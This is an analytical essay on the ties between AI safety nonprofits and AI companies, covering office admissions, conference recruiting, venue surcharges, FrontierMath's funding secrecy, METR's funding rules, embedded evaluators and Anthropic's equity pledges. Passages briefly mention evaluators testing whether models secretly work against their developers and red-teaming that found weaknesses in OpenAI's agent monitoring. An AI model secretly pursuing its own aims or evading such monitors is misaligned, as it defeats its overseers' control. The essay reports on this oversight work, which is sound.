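The reader who had asked about harm recruits people into AI safety in France. They had assumed Lightcone would admit only people whose judgement it trusted, and they suggested choosing members more carefully or training them better. They also wanted Lightcone to say who was doing the damage instead of casting doubt on everyone who brings people into the field.

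Pace replied that the offices were meant to serve the effective altruism community, and that Lightcone had no right to decide who belonged to it. He had tried to be a good custodian of the community's resources, so he admitted people he didn't particularly respect and made a special effort to welcome people such as the first effective altruist from a given country.

Lightcone invited people to its offices if it respected their work or if they were in good standing in the community, for example because they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. It kept out people who had broken important norms, for instance by lying, and people it expected others to find unpleasant or frightening. By the offices' last year, Pace was basing his decisions mainly on good standing.

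Good standing was a poor test for admission. Pace thought that Bankman-Fried, who did the community the most harm, would have got in by asking if the offices had existed five years earlier. Habryka gave in to pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and came to think this was probably a terrible mistake.

Pace also doubted that better filtering would have been enough. He compared the offices to a well-run recruitment department in a company that cheats its customers. The department's staff may be decent people, but their work still helps the company. The comparison assumes that the offices would have benefited AI companies no matter who the members were. Another reader objected that a project can do good even if the community around it does harm overall. This seems right, since an office that sent very few people to AI companies would have done little for those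 companies.

But filtering takes time. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in an office, and ideally half, to understand how it was working. Before the closure, he interviewed the leaders of three organisations based there and 13 other members, for about 45 minutes each. He learned of benefits he had missed and became more hopeful about building something similar.

Lightcone later became more selective. Its second site opened as Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts programmes and events and charges for most of what it provides. A member of the team wrote in early 2025 that only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff, had a permanent place there. He felt good about supporting all of them, but would have felt at least conflicted about supporting everyone from the old offices. Lighthaven's large events still bring in people from other communities. Lightcone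 ended up with roughly what the French recruiter had proposed, but on a much smaller scale.

### How four offices treat company staff

Constellation is the largest of the offices compared here. More than 200 people a week use its Berkeley workspace, including some from industry, according to its 2026 job advertisement, *Program Coordinator (UX)*. The nonprofit FAR.AI runs FAR.Labs nearby and describes the office's terms in *Programs*. Manifund opened Mox in San Francisco in February 2025. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, set out their plans in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*.

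| Office | Who it is for | What users pay | AI company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | Selected people and teams working on AI safety | Nothing for Visiting Fellows | Already among its users |
| FAR.Labs | People and organisations committed to "trustworthy & secure AI" | Nothing for up to four weeks, then a fee that covers costs | No stated policy |
| Mox | Safety researchers, effective altruist charities, start-ups and AI company staff | Subsidised fees | Wanted, mainly at weekends |
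| LISA | Mostly researchers with a record of good safety work | Nothing for a limited number of short visits; residents pay varying rates | Has hosted researchers affiliated with Anthropic |

Constellation seems to judge people mainly by their work, not their employer. Its staff assess membership applications on "fit and theory of change". A theory of change is an account of how the applicant's work would make AI safer. A safety researcher at an AI company could easily give one, but an engineer who trains larger models there would struggle to. Constellation's Visiting Fellowship, which pays for housing and travel, is open to anyone who works full-time on AI safety.

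The two organisations with the clearest public position also consider it a success when people move to AI companies. Constellation advertises that dozens of people from its programmes have taken safety jobs at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Fox and colleagues consider helping residents get safety jobs in industry part of LISA's mission, and they list the major AI companies among London's attractions. Habryka saw such moves as a reason to close his office. Admission rules can't resolve this disagreement between him and the two organisations about whether safety jobs at AI companies do good.

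LISA's existing members have a lot of influence over who joins, because the people who judge applicants include an advisory board of representatives from member organisations. These representatives know the field well, but they are also choosing their own neighbours and may prefer people they already like or agree with. Under its *Membership overview*, LISA can withdraw membership from anyone "in its complete discretion", including a single employee of a member organisation. LISA could already use this rule against a persistent recruiter without having banned recruiting, but members can't know in advance what would get them removed.

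FAR.Labs has the vaguest criterion, a commitment to trustworthy and secure AI. Every large AI company would claim to meet it, so admission depends on who reads the applications.

Mox wanted AI company staff to use its space from the start. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, was puzzled that the safety hubs were all in Berkeley when so much important AI work happens in San Francisco. He wanted to bring effective altruists and safety researchers together with the city's technology industry and AI companies. In a 2025 funding application, Mox described itself as a "weekend office" where people from Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR could work and socialise, without limiting the offer to the companies' safety teams.

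Mox said it intended to provide a space for AI company employees on nights and weekends, but a later strategy note said it wasn't doing a great job of this. The note suggests connecting company staff with safety people through workshops, happy hours and karaoke, and also building an "independent counterweight" to the companies, which might include organising protests. These would be awkward to combine, because an OpenAI engineer may not want to spend time where people are planning a protest outside her workplace, and the protesters may not want her there either.

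Chen also acknowledged that without enough donations, Mox would put more effort into finding clients who could pay well, even if they didn't share its mission. Any office with a long lease and uncertain funding has the same incentive.

Universities are often more willing to sell access. Companies can buy membership in the Stanford Center for AI Safety's Industry Affiliates Program and pay another $75,000 to send a visiting scholar. The centre makes member-funded research public and releases its software openly, so a company gets little private information, but it does get contacts and the right to associate itself with Stanford.

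### EA Global

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a series of conferences called EA Global. Attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, which makes the conferences unusually useful for recruiting. The centre accepted about 84 per cent of the 3,460 people who applied in 2024.

According to *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, the Centre for Effective Altruism mainly looks for attendees who have a good understanding of effective altruism and a plausible plan to act on it. It sometimes also admits people who are less invested in the movement but whose professional background could help others. An AI company recruiter could qualify on either ground. The centre may turn away people who mainly want to socialise or who have caused problems before.

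The centre doesn't appear to have a public rule on AI company recruiters. Its code of conduct covers harassment, discrimination and using the conference app to arrange dates, but not job offers. AI companies have recruited openly at its conferences. A person who had run Google DeepMind's stall at two of them said they were there to promote alignment jobs, but would answer questions about capabilities jobs. In 2024 a critic of OpenAI proposed no longer giving the company a place at the conferences' organisation fair. The centre doesn't seem to have announced any such policy. Three Anthropic recruiters registered for the San Francisco conference in early 2026.

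Donors help pay for those recruiters to attend. The default ticket costs $500, while the average cost per attendee in 2024 was about $1,600. If costs are still similar, a recruiter with a default ticket receives a subsidy of about $1,100.

Admission seems to be getting more open. The centre planned three conferences for 2026, with a single application for all three (IvanB, 2026). Before the London conference in May, Solar (2026) called the admissions bar "more accessible than people often assume" and reported more applications than the year before.

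When a reader suggested admitting everybody, the organisers replied that many more unsuitable people would apply, chance conversations would become less useful, and senior people might stop coming. The same reasoning could support a limit on recruiters, since a researcher who spends the weekend declining job offers has less reason to return.

### Respectability and contact

Critics of AI companies worry that shared space makes capabilities work look respectable without anyone having to defend it. A new researcher might see people she admires having lunch with someone who trains frontier models and, because nobody objects, conclude that the job is acceptable. She would also already have a friend at the company when it advertises a job. Some effective altruists want to treat such work as shameful, which is difficult when the people who do it regularly use the same office.

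Friendly contact may also discourage criticism. Habryka reported in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that several influential people had privately asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments or threaten their authors with moderation. Some of this material was about OpenAI's apparent failure to take alignment seriously. None of them had publicly argued against the posts. He didn't say whether they had ties to OpenAI, and their requests concerned a website rather than an office, but the incidents still suggest that a close community can put pressure on critics. He added that many researchers believed they thought better away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work had improved.

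However, company staff are the people safety advocates most need to persuade. In a testimonial that Constellation chose to publish, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says that talking to safety researchers at Constellation was "an essential part" of how he formed his views on threats from AI and on research priorities. Marks works on safety, so his testimonial shows that these conversations can influence a safety researcher's priorities, but not that they would change the mind of someone on a capabilities team.

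Contact can also help outsiders hear about problems early. Mox mentions in its strategy note that METR was considering offices very close to the major AI companies, so at least one evaluator seems to find being nearby useful. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has staff who work at Constellation. Knowing people from the companies may have made that arrangement easier, but Redwood is well known enough that OpenAI could have found it without shared office space.

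Whistleblowing is a limited argument for shared offices. An employee who is worried about her company is more likely to speak to somebody she already trusts, and a safety office is a good place to meet that person. But she only needs one such contact, and a busy shared office is a bad place to pass on secrets. If information leaks, her managers may suspect employees who regularly go there. Informal conversations also have little legal protection. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but not those who only tell a friend at a nonprofit.

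Whether contact does more good than harm depends partly on which way people move. In the earlier replaceability example, an engineer who left safety work for capabilities work added 2 units to the company's progress and cost safety work 3. If another engineer moves in the opposite direction and the same figures apply, the two moves cancel out. Suppose an office leads four people into capabilities work each year and one person out of it:

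- Added capabilities progress: (4 − 1) × 2 = 6 units
- Lost safety work: (4 − 1) × 3 = 9 units

Moves into safety teams at AI companies should be counted separately, because people disagree about whether they are a benefit. Constellation's figure of "dozens" combines safety jobs at companies, nonprofits and government institutes. No office seems to publish how many company employees left for independent safety work after spending time at the office, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

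An office could still invite company staff to events without making them members. In November 2025 Constellation held a day-long workshop where industry professionals could hear technical talks and question leading safety researchers. An event like this lets researchers put their arguments to company staff without giving anyone a permanent desk, months of access to unpublished ideas or the standing of a member. Constellation argues that a permanent workspace can build trust in a way a conference can't, because trust takes time to develop. That is a good reason to give desks to safety researchers from AI companies, whose work the members can discuss and criticise, but a much weaker reason to give one to a recruiter, who would use the same trust to fill jobs.

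## Taking, refusing or surcharging AI companies' money

Donors cover roughly two-thirds of the $1,600 it costs for an AI company's recruiter to attend EA Global. The organisers could charge her the full cost, charge her more than that, or turn her away. Any safety nonprofit with something to sell to AI companies can similarly refuse their money, accept it on terms that protect its independence, or add a surcharge.

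The best choice depends largely on what the nonprofit sells. A meeting room is equally useful whoever pays for it, but an evaluation of a model is only useful if people believe it. They have less reason to believe it if the model's developer paid the evaluator.

### Lighthaven's hypothetical surcharge

No safety organisation appears to have published a rule that AI companies must pay a surcharge. The idea comes from an argument about Lighthaven, the venue that Lightcone runs in Berkeley. Mikhail Samin, a former donor, reported in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025) that Oliver Habryka would let AI companies use the venue to recruit for capabilities work, perhaps at a higher price "as a tax".

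Habryka replied that this was technically true but everything depended on the size of the tax. He suggested charging three or four times the usual cost of hosting such an event, "or maybe even more". He also thought the surcharge might cover a large part of Lightcone's operating costs for many months, which seems unlikely at three or four times the usual cost unless the event is enormous.

This was a stated willingness, and nobody in the discussion named a recruiting event that an AI company had held at Lighthaven. As evidence that the venue already helped the companies, Samin cited an event, apparently the Progress Conference, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken. Nobody suggested that OpenAI had used it for recruiting or paid a surcharge. Habryka defended inviting Altman, because he wants the venue to bring together people he thinks are harming the world.

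Samin later retitled his post *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. In the comments, one reader remembered an older remark in which Habryka seemed to expect such rentals and hadn't given the impression that the price would be high, but nobody produced the remark. Habryka said that Lightcone should have "some price for basically anything", and that he expected the surcharge to be very high in some cases.

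### When a surcharge becomes a ban

Habryka argued that at a high enough price, the company would almost certainly pay more for the event than it gained. A commenter pointed out that a company willing to pay presumably expects to benefit. It might overestimate the event's value, but a venue can't plan on that. A price above what the event is worth to the company therefore works as a ban.

That limit may be lower than it looks, because the company can go elsewhere. Suppose a weekend event costs the venue $50,000 to host, and this is also its normal price. An AI company expects to make hires there worth $300,000 to it. A hotel would also charge $50,000, but fewer good candidates would come, so the hires would be worth only $220,000. The company would come out ahead at the hotel by:

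$220,000 − $50,000 = $170,000

The most it would pay the safety venue is the price that leaves it equally well off:

$300,000 − $170,000 = $130,000

Three times the normal price is $150,000, so in this example the company would choose the hotel over paying Habryka's surcharge. If the hotel attracted so few candidates that the hires were worth only $100,000, the company would pay up to $250,000 for the venue and would accept three or four times the normal price. The same multiple can therefore deter some customers and still be well below what others would pay.

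Below the limit, the venue has to weigh the good it can do with its surplus against the harm the company can do with its gain. The last two columns of this table give the break-even point. A figure of 2 means the deal does more good than harm if a dollar of benefit to the company does less than twice as much harm as a dollar does good when the venue spends it.

| Price | Venue's surplus | Company's net gain | Break-even if the company cuts capabilities spending to pay | Break-even if it doesn't |
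|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | $80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $75,000 | $25,000 | $55,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| $125,000 | $75,000 | $5,000 | 15 | 0.9 |
| $150,000 | None, because the company books the hotel | None | – | – |

The fourth column supports Habryka's position. At $125,000, the venue gets nearly all the benefit, leaving the company only $5,000 better off than at the hotel. Someone who thinks capabilities work is very harmful could still accept that deal.

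But the fifth column is more realistic for the largest customers. The fourth column applies only if every dollar the company pays the venue is a dollar it can't spend on building models, which seems unlikely when a company worth $1.5 trillion rents a venue in Berkeley for a weekend. The company gets hires worth an extra $80,000 whatever the venue charges. In the fifth column, the deal only makes sense if a dollar's worth of help to capabilities work does slightly less harm than a dollar of venue income does good. Many of Lighthaven's donors probably wouldn't accept that.

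The venue also has to guess the most the company would pay, and the company has an incentive to understate it. If the event takes a weekend that a safety programme would have used, the venue should subtract the value of that programme too.

### Donors and principles

Samin's main complaint was that donors had expected Lighthaven to be used differently. Its website described a space for events that "help people think better and to improve humanity's long-term trajectory", and some of his friends had donated on that understanding. They regretted it when they heard about the possible rentals. He later said he knew of two unhappy donors. He also somewhat regretted his own donation, which he had made to thank Lightcone for a venue he enjoyed.

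Habryka doubted that these donors were typical. He thought almost all donors would accept a small benefit to an AI company if the company paid enough to replace their donations, and he invited Samin to survey them. Neither seems to have run a survey. One would be worthwhile, because losing three donors who each give $25,000 would eliminate the $75,000 surplus in the example.

Donors pay for less of Lighthaven than Samin's complaint might suggest. According to Habryka, the venue mostly funds itself, and its net cost is about 10 per cent of Lightcone's budget. One commenter suggested letting donors restrict their gifts to the LessWrong website. That would reassure some people, but, as with any restricted grant, it could free other money for the venue. Habryka asked donors who object to tell him, but a published policy would be more useful because donors could read it before giving.

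The objection from principle applies whatever donors expected. Someone who believes it's wrong to help build dangerous AI won't do it for more money, just as a pacifist wouldn't sell a gun at four times the normal price. Habryka accepted that this was "a real criticism" of his position but found it very strange. The commenter who had questioned his economics thought it wasn't crazy to always charge a company more than the event was worth to it. This has the same result as refusing, but lets the venue say it turns nobody away.

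Refusing also means the venue gives up money it could have spent on safety work. A surcharge is most defensible when the company has an equally good alternative and would pay extra mainly for comfort or convenience. It is much harder to defend for a recruiting event, where the company would be paying for access to people who trust the venue.

### What happened with FrontierMath

Epoch AI charges AI companies for its work but doesn't add a surcharge. It aims for prices "at least on par with industry consultants", so that its donors don't accidentally subsidise its clients. It spends any profit mainly on public research. It also looks for projects with public results and asks for full editorial independence over anything publishable. These are stated intentions, and Epoch allows exceptions, such as private advice to governments on sensitive subjects.

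FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, shows why price isn't enough. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to about 50 problems, which Epoch planned to withhold. The amount OpenAI paid doesn't seem to be public. OpenAI agreed not to train models on the material, but only verbally.

Epoch published its first paper on the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's funding. It disclosed the funding in a revision on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25 per cent. Tamay Besiroglu, then still at Epoch, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement.

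The mathematicians who wrote the problems had the most reason to complain. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was providing money, but hadn't done so systematically and hadn't named the company. A mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI could therefore have worked for it unknowingly. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

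The secrecy also made o3's score harder to trust. Epoch was still finishing the withheld set in January, so nobody outside OpenAI could use it to check the result. The released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That version was different from the one announced in December, and OpenAI had probably allowed more computing power in its own test, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. If Epoch had finished the withheld set before OpenAI published a score, Epoch could have settled much of the argument in a few days.

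Epoch now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, and its public client list includes OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath. That promise would have prevented the secrecy but not OpenAI's access to the solutions. Epoch has continued to work with OpenAI, which is listed twice for 2026, once for an audit of FrontierMath's data and once for software to check answers to a newer collection of open problems. Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot for that collection. Using unsolved problems is a good way to avoid the access dispute, because there are no solutions yet for a client to see.

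The list gives the size of most donations but not of company contracts, and it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. It shows that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all been clients, but readers can't work out what share of Epoch's income comes from AI companies. That share matters more than the names, because a nonprofit can risk displeasing a client that provides only 2 per cent of its income.

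### Company money through a fund or foundation

A nonprofit can put some distance between itself and a company by taking the company's money through an intermediary. One such intermediary, the AI Safety Fund, dates from October 2023 and has a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

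The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, administered the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund itself since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Pooling the companies' money still helps, because no single company's gift pays for a particular grant. But the change removed the main safeguard, because applicants whose projects would embarrass the companies now apply to the companies' own association.

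The Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million. They include FAR.AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Apollo Research, which received money to build monitors that look for AI agents secretly pursuing their own aims. None of these projects sounds like a favour to the companies. But the list doesn't show whether the Forum rejected applicants for being too critical, and the rest of the money is for "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent problems.

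The grants average about half a million dollars, too little to make an established organisation dependent on the fund, but they do create an indirect tie. Apollo Research now evaluates OpenAI's models and SecureBio evaluates Anthropic's, so each judges a company that helped pay for its earlier work. A sentence in each published evaluation would be enough to disclose this.

The OpenAI Foundation could be a far larger source of money. Aivensa's *OpenAI Foundation commits at least $1 billion* (2026), a news digest from March, reports a plan to spend the money on curing diseases, economic opportunity, AI resilience and community programmes. The announcement named no specific grants, and outsiders can't check who received money or on what terms without a published list. The foundation also doesn't appear to have a public rule that protects grantees who criticise OpenAI.

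It is debatable whether the foundation's grants count as company money. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a finding that lowers the company's value also reduces what the foundation can give away. A university biology department can probably ignore that, but an organisation that tests OpenAI's models can't. It should at least ask for several years' money in advance, on terms that give the foundation no right to review its results. A harsh report could then lose it the next grant but not the current one.

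### Refusing the money

The evaluator METR is one of the clearest current examples of an organisation refusing AI companies' money. METR says it has not accepted funding from them and, according to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments. It also declines gifts from employees of frontier companies. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

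METR's *Why donate?* argues that independent funding lets METR choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. An evaluator whose next contract depends on the company may soften a conclusion without anybody asking it to, or spend its time on tests the company finds convenient. Refusing payment removes that temptation, so the evaluator doesn't have to prove that it resisted.

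The policy is expensive because METR has to use donors' money to compete with AI companies' salaries. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained in a forum post that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR needs people who can follow those arguments, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

So far donors have provided the money METR needs. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $17 million from a group of philanthropic donors. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. Few evaluators are well known enough to raise that much, so METR's success doesn't show that a new group could afford to follow the same rule.

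METR does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for use of their models. This is a payment in kind, which METR describes as significant and uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. MATS received a similar gift from OpenAI in March 2026, and its *Financial Transparency* estimates the value of that ChatGPT and coding access at $120,000. A similar estimate from METR would help readers judge how much losing the tokens would affect it.

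With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy many of the tokens it needs, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model, so the companies still control something it depends on. This problem already existed at an earlier stage of METR's work, when *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quoted it as saying that companies had given it non-public access and compute credits, but that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

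A ban on company payments does not remove an organisation's other ties to AI companies, which critics also question. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, an Argentine article, notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic.

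The grantmaker Astralis has a similar rule, but presumably for a different reason, since it doesn't certify models. A funder with AI company donors might hesitate to support a group that campaigns against those companies. Astralis also funds METR, so its rule helps keep AI companies' money from reaching METR indirectly.

Public refusals like these seem rare, perhaps partly because most safety nonprofits have never received an offer from an AI company and would look presumptuous if they adopted a rule against accepting one.

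### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access close to an employee's. Altman promised the same at OpenAI, and both companies have started, though on very different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work at the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing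 what it covers.

Anthropic does not give every evaluator those terms. Evaluators on the lowest of its three planned tiers, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest pilot with a stated length, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

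Apollo negotiated some useful protections, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its report. It can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so.

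The limits on access are more serious. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics make a similar point. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a reposted NPR story, the researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, which would put off most people with something embarrassing to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

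| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limit | Does the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Narrow redactions | No |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish | Unclear |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Testing models' abilities and behaviour | Still at an early stage | Unclear |
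| METR | OpenAI | Looking for misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed | No |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Testing whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff it can consult | Unclear |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models | Unclear |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring training by examining what happens inside models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Unclear |

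The two "no" answers follow from METR's own rule. For the others, public discussion has focused on access, and neither company appears to have fully explained who pays. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed funding among the questions that the September promises left unanswered. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Accenture is a commercial consultancy, so it presumably charges for Faculty's work.

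Anthropic's stated standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, which leaves room for a modest fee. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Both are sensible, but an evaluator can follow them and still want the company to invite it back.

Goodfire is the hardest to call independent. It will publish some findings, but its main job is to help OpenAI debug and improve its models, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but "technical service" would be a clearer name for it, with "assessor" kept for groups whose main readers are outside the company.

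Limited access can weaken an evaluation even when the evaluators take no money from the company. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and left so much of the analysis to AI agents that they warned readers about its reliability. Still, METR has published serious criticism based on access inside AI companies. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. It had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Companies probably find such reports easier to accept when they can fix the weaknesses before publication.

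NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between AI companies and evaluators as lopsided, since there are no common rules on what a company must show an evaluator. The companies also choose who evaluates them. Financial auditing has a similar weakness, because companies pay their own auditors. American law partly addresses this by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. A comparable rule for AI would stop a firm from helping to train a model and then certifying it, but the AI company would still pay the firm that certifies its model.

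A better arrangement would be for all the companies to pay into a common fund and for somebody else to choose the evaluators. The cost would be small. If an experienced evaluator costs $400,000 a year, a pilot like Apollo's comes to:

6 × $400,000 × (4 ÷ 12) = $800,000

The $10 million in the AI Safety Fund would have paid for 12 of those. The fund had an outside administrator, Meridian, until Meridian closed and the companies' own association took over.

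## Donations from people paid by AI companies

A nonprofit that sells nothing to AI companies can still receive money that came from them, because many AI company employees give to charity. METR and Astralis refuse donations from these employees, but most safety groups don't appear to have a public rule about them.

### How binding each arrangement is

No safety office, conference or fellowship appears to require people from AI companies to donate before it admits them. The closest precedent is Founders Pledge, whose members sign a legally binding promise to give away a share of what they make when they sell their businesses. The promise is the same whatever the business does, so it isn't a response to capabilities work.

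A public pledge to donate is usually not legally binding. Members of Giving What We Can, a group connected with effective altruism, promise to donate at least 10 per cent of their income for the rest of their working lives, but nobody can sue them if they stop. An employer's matching scheme gives people a financial reason to donate, and employees who decline lose only the match.

Informal expectations are the loosest arrangement. In its fundraiser for 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure argued that people who benefit from its work have a strong reason to "donate back", though nothing happens to those who don't. It didn't single out AI company staff, but it claimed that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

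### Anthropic's matching scheme

Anthropic employees can pledge part of their shares to charity, and the company adds shares of its own. The terms depend on when the employee joined. In 2022 Anthropic advertised jobs with a match of three shares for every one pledged, on up to half of an employee's equity. A later version of its careers page, quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, lists a match of one share for every one pledged, on up to 25 per cent of equity. The change seems to date from the start of 2025.

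Anthropic kept the old terms for people who had pledged under them. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the plan documents Anthropic filed before its share listing still give longer-serving employees a three-for-one match on donations and newer employees a one-for-one match.

The difference is large. Suppose two employees each have $2 million in equity and pledge as much as the scheme will match:

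| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Anthropic adds | $3,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Charities receive | $4,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part. Canelakes cites an estimate by TechCrunch that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. That is an average match of 2.3 to one. If every pledge earns one of the two rates, about 65 per cent of the pledged stock must be on the old terms:

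(0.65 × 3) + (0.35 × 1) = 2.3

People who joined Anthropic early will probably direct most of this money. Few people expected there to be so much. When Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $60 billion, one forum commenter estimated that founders and employees would give $90 million a year before any matching donations. Another guessed that donations would total between $250 million and $1 billion. The pledged stock is now worth more than $20 billion, although very little of it has reached a charity.

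Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that shareholders bear the cost of this generosity. The scheme also restricts donors. One employee who pledged half their equity to tax-exempt charities now thinks this may have been a mistake, because the benefit of political donations might outweigh the match and the tax savings.

A donation scheme also helps a company hire. A source told The Verge that OpenAI had used the prospect of donating equity to attract staff, and then allowed it about 18 months late. OpenAI eventually opened donations to current and former employees with eligible shares, but gave them little time to decide. Anthropic's old terms must have been even more attractive to altruistic recruits. Someone choosing between a nonprofit job and Anthropic could reasonably think that directing $4 million to charity would do more good than their own research.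 If the scheme drew many such people away from nonprofits, its donations partly replace work the field lost as a result.

### The founders' pledges and the money so far

In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each Anthropic co-founder's wealth, which made the seven founders' 80 per cent pledge worth about $21 billion:

7 × $3.7 billion × 0.8 = $20.7 billion

By November it was worth $112 billion, because investors valued the company much more highly. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

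According to Canelakes, the registration document describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

The founders can give away this much equity without losing control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives a company they own 50.1 per cent of the votes in most shareholder decisions. The share has no economic value, so it is separate from the stock they have promised to donate. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that, according to the form's exhibits, Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. At least two charities therefore seem to own Anthropic stock without controlling its votes.

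Anthropic says it has dedicated roughly 20 per cent of its shares to the "public good", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. That figure makes sense only if it includes the roughly 8 per cent promised by the founders, since the company's own fund has 5 per cent, and employee pledges and the match add about another 5. The seven founders could still decide to keep the shares they have promised, which make up nearly half of the total.

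The company's fund differs from personal donations because Anthropic owns it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people, and its main example is helping workers whom AI harms. It says safety research belongs inside the company because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. Independent safety groups will probably receive little from the fund.

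| Source | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | $112bn at $83 a share | Revocable; they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| Employees | About $23bn at $95 | Pledged; many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | About $53bn at $95 | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $74bn at $87.64 | Holds the shares; no timetable for grants |
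| Anthropic's gift to Bay Area nonprofits | $50m | First $500,000 paid out |

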